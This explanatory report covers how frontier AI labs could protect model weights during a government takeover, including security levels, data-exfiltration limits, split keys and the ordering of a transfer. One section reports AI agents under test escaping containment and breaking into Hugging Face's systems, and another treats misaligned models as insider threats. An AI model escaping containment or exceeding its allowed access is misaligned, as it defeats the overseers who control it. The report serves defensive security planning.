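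At SL4, the security team also grows to about 100 people, from at least two dozen at SL3, and can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. A team with this power could block a rushed handover, but the new owner might replace the people who refused, as the administration did with the security officials at USAID.

### How an SL5 lab would work

Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the internet. The machines that use the model weights directly sit in "weight enclaves" within this network. A program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it can run in an enclave, and the signature lets the machines reject any altered version. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, but they can send it requests from elsewhere on the network.

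The rooms are windowless, with interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Shielding stops equipment from leaking signals that someone outside could read. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how material is stored in the room.

Few commercial data centres meet these conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet even SL4, so a lab that rents its machines might need a special arrangement or its own building.

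The US is still developing its standards. In July 2026 its standards agency, NIST, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps in AI data centres by comparing them with older supercomputing sites. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

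An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. RAND therefore exempts the copies that serve customers from the isolation in its SL5 benchmark, and calls for more research on how to protect them. This is a serious gap, because a thief needs only one copy. Thiergart and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as labs approach fully automated AI research, because using a model internally may then be worth more than selling access to it. A government could avoid the problem by taking over a model and withdrawing it from sale, but it would have to replace the lost revenue.

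The same restrictions would complicate a lawful transfer. The draft standard requires large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted disks. The new holder of an SL5 model would therefore need to receive it by courier or take over the building that contains it, which would avoid making another copy.

### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can make weights slower to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The minimum copying time is the size of the weights divided by the outgoing rate. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second. At one megabyte (8 million bits) a second, it takes about 11.6 days.

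*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compressing a model's weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. Its main tests used small open models, so the effect on frontier models is uncertain. RAND advises labs to assume that weights could be compressed to a tenth of their actual size or less and still be useful.

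| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Time with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year (about 1.6 kilobytes a second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (about 0.3 kilobytes a second) | 100 years | 10 years |

Even the 5% limit gives only two years of protection with this margin. That may be enough for a model that will soon be outdated. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software undetected.

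These limits are easy to set too loosely. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping some research output below 1% of the weights a year, but also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 researchers. Together, they could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month allows the same total. That matches the 5% limit only for a 12-terabyte model, so a lab with a smaller model would have to rely on the stricter SL4 rule.

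RAND's experts disagreed about whether strict output limits would make a model unusable. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text (5,000 words) a day, so a million users would receive roughly 30 GB a day. Under the 5% limit, a one-terabyte model could send out only 50 GB a year, which those users would reach in less than two days. The limit therefore suits internal research much better than a public service, unless the lab finds a way to separate customers' answers from the machines that hold the weights.

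Brown and colleagues also recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help identify a stolen copy. Watermarks don't prevent theft, but if the seller's and the buyer's copies had different marks after a handover, investigators might be able to tell which one had leaked.

### Current security at the labs

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced stronger security, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early controls on outgoing data. It said these measures were meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. Anthropic was therefore not claiming SL4, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders left a gap at SL3 too.

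Outside judgements are harsher but less specific. In 2024 RAND concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5. In 2025 a former defence official told Harris and Harris that foreign spies had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, but gave no public evidence. The task force's draft of March 2026, to which security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

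*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from American intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state espionage, says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes having at least ten security staff with direct experience of state-level operations, so these hires meet a need. They don't show what security level either lab has reached, and no frontier lab appears to have published an independent assessment that places it at SL4 or above.

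### The time and cost of reaching SL5

The task force has not brought forward its target date for SL5. In May 2025, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), it had about 40 people and wanted to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 it had about 100 people working on technical questions, and its target was 2028 or 2029. The plan is for labs to prepare so that they could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

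Those six months don't include the time needed to construct shielded buildings or get new chips. A lab that began preparing when a government announced a takeover would be years too late. RAND suggests labs in a hurry start the slow work early, while adding the basic measures they still lack.

Reliable public estimates of the total cost, or of how much SL5 would slow research, are hard to find, but some causes of delay are clear. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to the weights. At SL5, restrictions on moving data between enclaves could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

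Suppose SL5 slows research by 25%, an invented figure. After two years, the lab would be six months behind where it would have been without SL5. A lab that started with a six-month lead would lose it if its rivals didn't adopt the same measures. This gives each lab a reason to wait for the others, and it is an argument for public funding or a rule that applies to all of them. Gekker and colleagues make a related case for public investment in security measures that a single company can't justify commercially.

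### Should the lab harden first?

The case for hardening first is that a transfer multiplies existing weaknesses, such as an incomplete list of copies.

But hardening takes time, and the model remains at risk in the meantime. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk of theft is 2% a year at the lab, 10% a year during a six-month move and 0.5% a year with the new holder. If the lab spends a year hardening first, and its own risk stays at 2% until the move, the delay is worthwhile only if hardening cuts the risk during the move by more than 30%. If hardening takes three years, the cut must exceed 90%. But if the new holder is no safer than the lab, hardening first is better even if it helps only a little.

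The opposing argument is that a private lab can't reach SL5 alone, so some government role has to come first. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private staff vetting can be good enough, and note that only governments and their contractors can use certain high-grade encryption devices. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

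A government could share classified warnings, supply equipment and help with vetting while the lab kept control of the weights. This would be a middle course between handing over the weights and going without help, but the lab would come to depend on officials who might later want to take it over.

Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. The records included security clearance forms and the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. A congressional investigation found that OPM had expelled one intruder in May 2014 without noticing another who had entered earlier that month.

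A foreign service could use the stolen forms to find people to bribe or threaten, including people the government might later choose to guard a model. OPM was a personnel office, so its failure is weak evidence about the agencies that would help secure a lab. But several American intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations breached despite heavy investment in security. The case for moving quickly depends on the 0.5% risk in the example above, and an official takeover doesn't guarantee a risk that low.

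Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder top-priority state operations, and even SL5 is meant only to stop most of them. If a lab had an 80% chance of stopping each attempt and a state tried once a year, the state would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once within two years and a 49% chance within three. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so a state that learned from its failures would do better.

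The real chance of success is unknown, and RAND points out that the cost of an attack is a poor guide to it. States reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so a new operation may cost them much less than an outsider would estimate. A lab under commercial pressure might also adopt weaker versions of the SL5 measures and still call them SL5.

Strong defences could still delay a theft until the model was less valuable, and they would stop many weaker attackers. But if a model would remain dangerous for decades, a delay of a few years would not be enough, and its developers would have to consider whether to train it at all.

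### When the insider is an AI agent

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

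The incident shows that software inside a lab can act without permission and that the lab may notice late. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, and in a week an unrestricted one-gigabit connection could carry a one-terabyte model about 75 times. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and there is no public evidence that they copied OpenAI's weights, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems will try to steal their own weights.

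Security planners have mostly assumed that insiders are people. RAND's recommendations might allow only 20 people to copy the weights, but a lab could have thousands of AI agents working on its systems. Staff vetting can't screen them, and two-person approval offers little protection if both approvals come from copies of the same model. Thiergart and colleagues include misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, among the insider threats to an SL5 lab. Their draft has no measures specifically for this threat yet, but they expect many of the defences against states to help.

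Limits on outgoing data apply to AI agents as well as spies. The draft also keeps AI-run experiments outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too, so a lab has to test its barriers. At SL4, RAND recommends running software inside the protected area that continually tries to reach the outside world, so that the lab finds gaps before an attacker uses them.

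A handover would make rogue agents harder to spot. The new holder's staff would not know what the agents normally do, and agents helping with the move would have a legitimate reason to copy files. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules on agents' access third in importance, although one of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. The new holder could stop every agent when it takes over and restart each one only after deciding what it may access. If the lab relied on agents to watch for intruders, people would have to do that work until those agents were restarted.

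## Two-person rules and split keys for model weights

Some of a lab's staff must be able to copy and decrypt the model weights, and in a handover the new holder's staff need the same ability. Two-person rules and split keys stop any of these people from acting alone. Much of the practice comes from nuclear weapons, which two allies sometimes control jointly.

### Two people at the weapon

American rules require at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

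Under the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. They must report a violation if someone alone in a zone had the chance to tamper, even if no tampering occurred. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. A lab could copy this team rule after a government takeover, when many staff might have only provisional clearances. In the earlier example, only three of the 60 people who handled the weights had full clearance on the first day, so at most three pairs could have worked at once under the rule.

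The Department of Defense has also kept anyone with access to secrets called Sigma 14 off these teams. Such information could help an adversary set off a weapon without permission or block its authorised use (Department of Energy, 2010). Someone who knows how to defeat the controls therefore can't be one of the two people at the weapon. A lab could similarly bar the engineers who write its key-management software from holding the keys.

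The two-person rule stops a lone insider, but not two people who have agreed to break the rules or an armed group that overpowers both authorized people.

### Two governments with a key each

Britain hosted up to 60 American Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, explain that British crews operated the missiles while American officers kept custody of the warheads. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Orders reached the two key-holders through separate chains of command, so each government had a veto.

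Planners at first meant to store the warheads separately, but preparing the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours. With the warheads fitted it took 15 minutes, and in May 1960 the two governments chose to keep them fitted. The US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, had been warned that this was hard to reconcile with exclusive American custody. If holding one firing key counted as custody, Britain could claim custody too.

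The keys were also less secure than they looked. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think it almost inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. They are less sure the American veto would have held against a British crew.

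Dual keys stop one partner from acting without the other, but they work less well for the partner with fewer people on site. If a company and a government each held a key to a model and the company's engineers ran all the machines, the government's key might give the government less protection than their agreement suggested.

### Coded locks

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe. US law required American custody of the nuclear weapons there, but at some airfields allied pilots sat in aircraft already loaded with American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. At a closed session on the visit two years later, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that the United States had kept "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962).

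Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, proposed an electronic lock whose master control would stay with the Americans. The committee had in mind a seizure of the weapons, which Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". French generals attempted such a revolt in Algeria a few months after the visit.

The lock, which became known as a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without entering the right code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

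That went further than the committee wanted. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons that were solely under American control, such as those on ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that American troops might be unable to use their own weapons if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. The committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

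A coded lock on a nuclear weapon stops someone who has the weapon but not the code, though it might also stop the weapon's rightful users. Encrypting model weights and keeping the key elsewhere works similarly. Later nuclear locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, but a thief can copy an encrypted file and keep guessing indefinitely, so the key has to be far too long to guess.

### The internet's root key

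Civilians also share control of the root key for the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers from the system, and these signatures ultimately depend on that single key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, calls the key the "global trust anchor" in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

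According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the root key sits inside tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which can destroy the key if they detect interference. The modules never connect to a network. Staff switch them on only under strict procedures, at ceremonies that outside volunteers help with and witness.

Fourteen of these volunteers are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two sites. Three of the seven must take part before anyone can use the key, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. Kolkman's duties as an officer included helping to open the deposit box that held the smart cards (*29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, 2017). A thief who robbed him at home would still have had to get into the guarded building where the box was. Seven more volunteers hold recovery shares, and IANA's *Root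 Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five shares to recover one of the keys.

IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root key, doesn't accept volunteers directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, a company that helps run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that four of the seven original recovery holders have left since 2010. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, held his share until 2021, and his successor started in 2022. In between, at most six people held shares, which was still enough for a recovery.

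ICANN's root key ceremonies show that shared control can survive many changes of personnel. Kolkman describes them as "remarkably uneventful". However, they take place only a few times a year, on dates planned well in advance. ICANN could also replace a stolen root key, but stolen weights would still work even if the lab replaced its own copy.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

The simplest way to divide a secret is to cut it into pieces. Some nuclear locks had a four-digit code, and two people each knew half of it. But either person could have tried the 100 possibilities for the other half, instead of all 10,000 codes. And if one forgot their half, the other couldn't open the lock without a backup.

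In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that avoids both problems. It divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. For k = 2, the scheme works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line

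f(x) = 11 + 5x modulo 17.

"Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so 21 becomes 4. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives. The three holders get its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 26, which becomes 9

To recover the secret, the first two holders find the slope from their shares, 4 − 16 = −12, which becomes 5 after adding 17. They then subtract the slope once to go back from x = 1 to x = 0, which gives 16 − 5 = 11. The second and third holders get the same answer. Their slope is 9 − 4 = 5, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 4 − 10 = −6, which becomes 11 after adding 17.

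The first holder can't learn anything about the secret from their share alone, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope and all the slopes were equally likely. For example, their share of 16 could come from a secret of 0 and a slope of 16, or from a secret of 1 and a slope of 15.

For a threshold of three, the line becomes a curve, a + bx + cx², which takes three points to determine. For a real encryption key, a prime number of about 78 digits replaces the number 17, but the method is the same. A lab would split the key rather than the weights, because each share is about as large as the secret. Five shares of a two-terabyte model would take up ten terabytes, while five shares of a typical key take up 160 bytes.

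The basic scheme works only if everyone hands in the correct share. If the second holder gave 5 instead of 4, the first two would calculate 10. The weights would fail to decrypt, but the two holders couldn't tell whose share was wrong without asking the third. More complex versions let holders check each share.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold, k, makes a key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost. A thief needs k shares to get the key, and the rightful holders lose it if fewer than k shares remain.

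| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few shares remain |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five of seven, as in root-key recovery | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Three-of-five is a reasonable choice if theft and loss would do equal harm. A government that feared theft much more might prefer four-of-five and accept a greater chance of losing the model.

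These figures are too optimistic for a handover, because the same event can affect several holders at once. If all five work for the lab, a new owner might dismiss them together, before anyone has collected their shares. Even a 2% chance of that would raise the risk of loss under three-of-five from 0.12% to about 2.1%. A 2% chance that three colleagues agree to take the weights would do the same to the risk of theft. Such agreement is plausible among people who share an employer and a grievance, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

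A lab can reduce this problem by choosing holders who answer to different organisations. Suppose the company appoints two holders, the government appoints two, and an independent trustee is the fifth. If decryption required three holders, neither the company nor the government could decrypt the weights alone, but either could do so with the trustee's help. The trustee would then decide every dispute between them and be an obvious target for bribery or threats. Requiring four holders would give both sides a veto, but either could then lock the other out by refusing to cooperate.

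### Passing shares to new holders

When control changes, the new holders need their own shares. The old holders could assemble the key and divide it again, but whoever controlled the computer that assembled it could keep a copy. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and three colleagues published a way for holders to renew their shares without putting the key together. In the example above, they could add 3x to the line, which changes the shares from 16, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 1 but leaves the secret at 11. In practice each holder contributes a random line of this kind, so nobody knows the total.

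Renewing the shares prevents a thief from combining shares from different periods to recover the secret. A thief who had the first holder's old share, 16, and the second holder's new share, 10, would calculate the wrong secret, 5.

Later methods, known as resharing, pass control to a different group. Each old holder treats their share as a secret and divides it among the new holders. Suppose the first two old holders, whose shares are 16 and 4, pick the lines 16 + 7x and 4 + 4x. On a straight line, the value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2, so each new holder doubles the number from the first old holder and subtracts the number from the second, again modulo 17.

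| New holder | Received from the first old holder | Received from the second old holder | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 26 − 12 = 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 − 16 = −10, which becomes 7 |

The new shares lie on the line 11 + 10x, modulo 17. The first two new holders can subtract 4 from 14 to find the slope, 10, and then calculate 4 − 10 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. This is the same secret as before, and no one assembled it during the transfer.

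The old shares still work, however. If the first two old holders kept 16 and 4, they could recover 11 at any time. Nobody can prove that a person has forgotten a number or destroyed every note of it. Four of the original root-key recovery holders have left, one fewer than the threshold of five. If all four had kept their shares and a fifth holder left with theirs, the former holders would have enough shares to meet the threshold, unless IANA had replaced the shares in the meantime.

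To shut out former holders, the new holder has to change the key itself. That means decrypting the weights, encrypting them under the new key and deleting the old encrypted files. At a gigabyte a second, this takes about 33 minutes for each copy of a two-terabyte model. Many systems encrypt the weights with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Changing only the second key is quicker, but anyone who kept the first can still read the files. Even changing both keys can't protect an encrypted copy that a former holder already took, because the old key still opens it.

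### Models that are running

Split keys can protect model weights in storage, in backups and in transit, but not once a machine has decrypted them. A model in service runs all day on many machines, and each has to decrypt the weights to do its calculations. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, stays locked until someone is ready to use it, and the root key leaves its safe for a few hours at a time.

Key-holders can't approve every decryption. If a lab had 1,000 servers and each restarted once a month, the key-holders would receive about 33 requests a day, and would probably start approving them without reading them. It would be more practical for them to approve a list of machines and programs. An automatic service would then release the key only to a machine that could prove it was on the list.

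Thiergart and colleagues propose chips that can provide this proof, using an identity the manufacturer builds in and a signed record of the software the chip has loaded. The chip would keep keys where the rest of the server couldn't read them, encrypt everything it sent to other chips, and possibly erase its data if someone tampered with it. On current AI chips, an attacker could still combine several permitted operations to extract data that none would reveal alone.

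Hardware of this kind protects the weights from the people who run the machines, but it doesn't restrict what those people do with the model. A small group that controlled a running system could have it plan cyberattacks without seeing the weights. To share control over use as well as copying, a lab also needs to require two people to approve actions such as removing safeguards, changing the model's standing instructions or starting an unusually large job.

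Split keys become useful again once the machines stop. If staff cut the power during an attempted seizure, the decrypted weights soon disappear from the chips' memory, and whoever captures the building has only encrypted files. Key-holders elsewhere can then decide whether the model restarts. This works only if the automatic key service is outside the building or also shuts down.

### What the labs have disclosed

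In 2023 Anthropic publicly recommended that no one at an AI lab should have permanent access to critical systems on their own. Staff would instead ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason. Anthropic called this multi-party authorisation, and the two-person approval it later introduced for its weights follows the same idea. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to research storage containing sensitive weights required approval from more than one party.

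These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe approvals, not split keys. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it divides its encryption keys among several people, or who would hold the shares if it did. The difference matters because software usually enforces approvals, and an administrator who can change that software may be able to approve their own request. Thiergart and colleagues would accept approvals or split keys for SL5, but want at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group to take part in every operation on the weights. The American security standard their draft builds on also suggests rotating approvers, so that the same two people have less opportunity to collude.

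## How to order the steps of a transfer

A new holder that changes the encryption keys on its first day may lock out the engineers who keep the model running. If it waits a year, the old staff can decrypt the weights until then. Most of the defences described so far depend on timing in the same way.

No one appears to have published a tested procedure for handing over a frontier lab, so the sequence below is a proposal. It draws on transfers planned in stages: the removal of uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, the return of Ukraine's warheads to Russia, the end of American oversight of the internet's naming system in 2016, and the US Army's routine for replacing one unit with another.

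### The steps and their conditions

| Step | What must be true before it starts |
|---|---|
| 1. Name one interim authority | Both holders, and any court or agency involved, agree in writing whose orders count until the switch |
| 2. Count and reduce copies | The interim authority has frozen new copying, and access logs are recording to a place neither team can alter |
| 3. Harden the present site | The inventory shows every remaining copy and who can reach it |
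| 4. Vet and retain staff | The lab knows which jobs need access to the weights and has set aside money for retention pay |
| 5. Test the new site | Vetted staff are there to run it |
| 6. Run both teams under one set of rules | The new site has passed its test |
| 7. Switch authority at a fixed time | The new team has run the system while the old team only watched |
| 8. Change the keys | Staff and suppliers have confirmed that they now take orders from the new holder |
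| 9. Remove old access | The new holder has decrypted and run the model with the new keys |
| 10. Audit | The auditors answer to neither team and can read all the logs |
| Throughout: keep a way to halt | Named people can stop all copying from step 2 until the audit ends |

Some steps can overlap. Vetting takes months, so it should begin while engineers are still hardening the site. But no step should start merely because its scheduled date has arrived. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of the domain name system, which it exercised partly through a contract with ICANN. The contract ran until September 2015, but the replacement arrangements weren't ready by then, so the government extended it by a year.

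Project Sapphire shows how weak or late authority can complicate a transfer. In 1993 Kazakhstan had about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba plant, left over from a Soviet submarine project. Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) describes how the plant's director quietly approached American diplomats that September. The President did not sign the order to remove the uranium until 7 October 1994, the day before the first aircraft left for Kazakhstan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) reports that the delay pushed the departure from 1 November towards winter, and blizzards then turned aircraft back. A team of 31 Americans repacked the uranium, and the Air Force flew it out on 20 and 21 November.

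The *Project Sapphire After Action Report* criticises "a lack of clear and forceful leadership" among the civilians and recommends an experienced mission commander, with the technical leader as a subordinate. This is the military members' view of their civilian colleagues, but the report also praises the civilians' technical work, so it doesn't read like a simple attack.

The old holder would usually be the best interim authority while a lab is being transferred, because it already has the staff and the weights. Similarly, in army doctrine, when one unit relieves another, the outgoing commander stays responsible until command passes, and also directs any incoming troops already in position. If the enemy attacks halfway through, everyone knows whose orders to follow. A bankrupt or hostile holder can't serve as the interim authority, so a court would have to appoint someone else.

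The count should come before hardening, so that nobody spends money protecting copies that could be deleted. It will probably turn up undeclared copies. Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* reports that the Sapphire team removed more uranium than the plant had declared.

Retention pay has to be available before staff learn of the transfer. Ulba's workers had gone months without wages. In July 1994, the American embassy in Moscow warned in a cable that thefts of nuclear material were more likely when workers were unpaid and demoralized (National Security Archive, 2014).

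The Sapphire team practised all summer with a portable processing plant before taking it to Kazakhstan. Before the internet transfer, ICANN and Verisign ran a version of the system that lacked the government's approval step alongside the real one for about three months and compared the results. A lab could send an outdated model of similar size to the new site by the planned route. If that model were stolen, the lab would lose little and would still learn something useful. Its engineers would check that the new team could run the model, that an unauthorised copy set off an alarm, and that no temporary files remained.

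While both teams are working, they need the same rules on copying and approvals, or staff will follow whichever set is looser. Army doctrine tells an incoming unit to keep the outgoing unit's habits so that the enemy doesn't notice the change. In a lab, keeping the same habits would help the defenders because they could still recognise normal activity.

The keys should change after authority does, because otherwise the old holder would have to look after a model it can't open. Resharing the existing keys isn't enough, because the old shares still work, so the new holder has to encrypt the weights again with new keys. It should keep the old keys and the copy of the weights they open until the new keys have worked at least once, because a mistake in the change could make the model unusable.

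### A way to halt

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause in a government AI project, and that the project should have to make a safety case at set checkpoints before continuing. In a handover, any one of several named people could stop copying, but restarting would need two people and the interim authority. False alarms would cause some delay, which is acceptable if copies can't be recalled.

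A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A one-gigabit connection could copy a two-terabyte model twice in nine and a half hours, but less than a quarter of it in one hour.

Halting should freeze the transfer and not reverse it. Sending the weights back would be another move, with the same risks.

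### Giving both sides a reason to continue

Ukraine and Russia first tried to negotiate the return of Ukraine's warheads on their own, but the deal they reached at Massandra in September 1993 collapsed almost immediately, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011). The United States then helped negotiate a staged exchange, and the warheads went back to Russia. Under the annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia would supply 100 tons of reactor fuel and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads, both within ten months. Ukrainian representatives could watch Russia dismantle the warheads.

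Each side could therefore see whether the other had delivered before it gave up much more. The last warhead left by 1 June 1996, within the planned period of about 28 months. Pifer also credits American money and the fixed dates of presidential meetings, which made officials in all three countries work faster.

A government could pay a lab in instalments, making each payment once outside inspectors confirm that the lab has completed the corresponding step. But a lab that sends a copy of its weights still has the original. Delivery in instalments therefore works better for things the old holder gives up, such as buildings, contracts and authority, or for a series of models, starting with the least dangerous.

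### Moving first or hardening first

The hazard model, which adds up yearly rates of theft, can compare moving first with hardening first over 18 months. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's risk of theft is 2% a year, that a year of hardening cuts it to 0.5%, and that a move takes six months and multiplies the current rate by five while it lasts. A lab that moves first faces 10% a year for six months, then 2% a year for the 12 months it spends hardening the new site. A lab that hardens first faces 2% a year for 12 months, then 2.5% a year during the six-month move.

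But hardening may not help with every danger of a move. The third row of the table shows the case where the move adds a fixed 8 percentage points to the lab's previous annual rate. An unhardened lab would still face 10% a year, but a hardened one would face 8.5%.

| Plan | Summed hazard | Chance of theft within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 6.8% |
| Harden first; the move multiplies the rate by five | 0.02 + 0.0125 = 0.0325 | 3.2% |
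| Harden first; the move adds 8 points | 0.02 + 0.0425 = 0.0625 | 6.1% |
| Harden first; the move adds 8 points but takes only three months | 0.02 + 0.02125 + 0.00125 = 0.0425 | 4.2% |

If a transfer multiplies the existing risk, hardening the old site before the move cuts the risk by more than half. If the transfer instead adds a fixed amount of risk, four fifths of that advantage disappears, and shortening the move helps more than hardening the old site.

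A handover probably both multiplies existing risks and adds new ones. If the danger is that twice as many people can now reach the weights, hardening helps, because each of them becomes harder to trick and can do less damage alone. It helps much less if the danger comes from a courier, a badly configured server at the new site or an account created for the move. Clement found a smaller rise in breaches at publicly traded hospitals, which is slight evidence that handovers multiply existing risks, though hospitals are very different from AI labs.

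In practice, hardening has to include the route and the new site as well as the old site. If the new holder already had a site with a 0.5% rate, moving first would give a summed hazard of 0.055. That is better than hardening first with the fixed addition but worse than hardening first with multiplication. This is another reason to test the new site early, since the test may show which case applies.

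### Moving the weights or changing control in place

The internet transfer did not require moving anything, so there was no shipment to intercept. When the government's contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016, its approval step ended and the same staff carried on, formally as part of a new ICANN affiliate. Nobody had to learn an unfamiliar system. A government could take over a lab in much the same way, by changing who gives the orders and leaving the weights where they are.

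The Sapphire planners considered paying for better guards at Ulba, but Kazakhstan couldn't afford the upkeep and the Americans would never have been sure that the uranium was safe. Moving the uranium to Tennessee solved the problem by removing it from Kazakhstan. The argument for moving is weaker for an AI lab, because copies of the weights can remain at the old site. Packing can also make theft easier. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the shipping containers made the uranium safe for anyone to handle, including a thief. Copying weights onto portable disks has the same drawback unless someone encrypts them and sends the key separately.

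In the closest AI case, which is small, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, but did not mention how the weights had arrived. The briefcase account therefore comes from a reporter who visited the following January. Neither source mentions whether the files were encrypted, who held the keys, or what happened to the disks.

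The two accounts also differ slightly on timing. According to Vox, scientists used the model for general research until August, when Venado moved to the secure network. The laboratory says the move happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, the weights arrived before the machine was on the secure network, which is the riskier order. The added risk may have been small, because Venado wasn't connected to the wider internet in either period. The move also cut off several research projects, which the laboratory could have avoided by putting the model on a machine that was already on the secure network.

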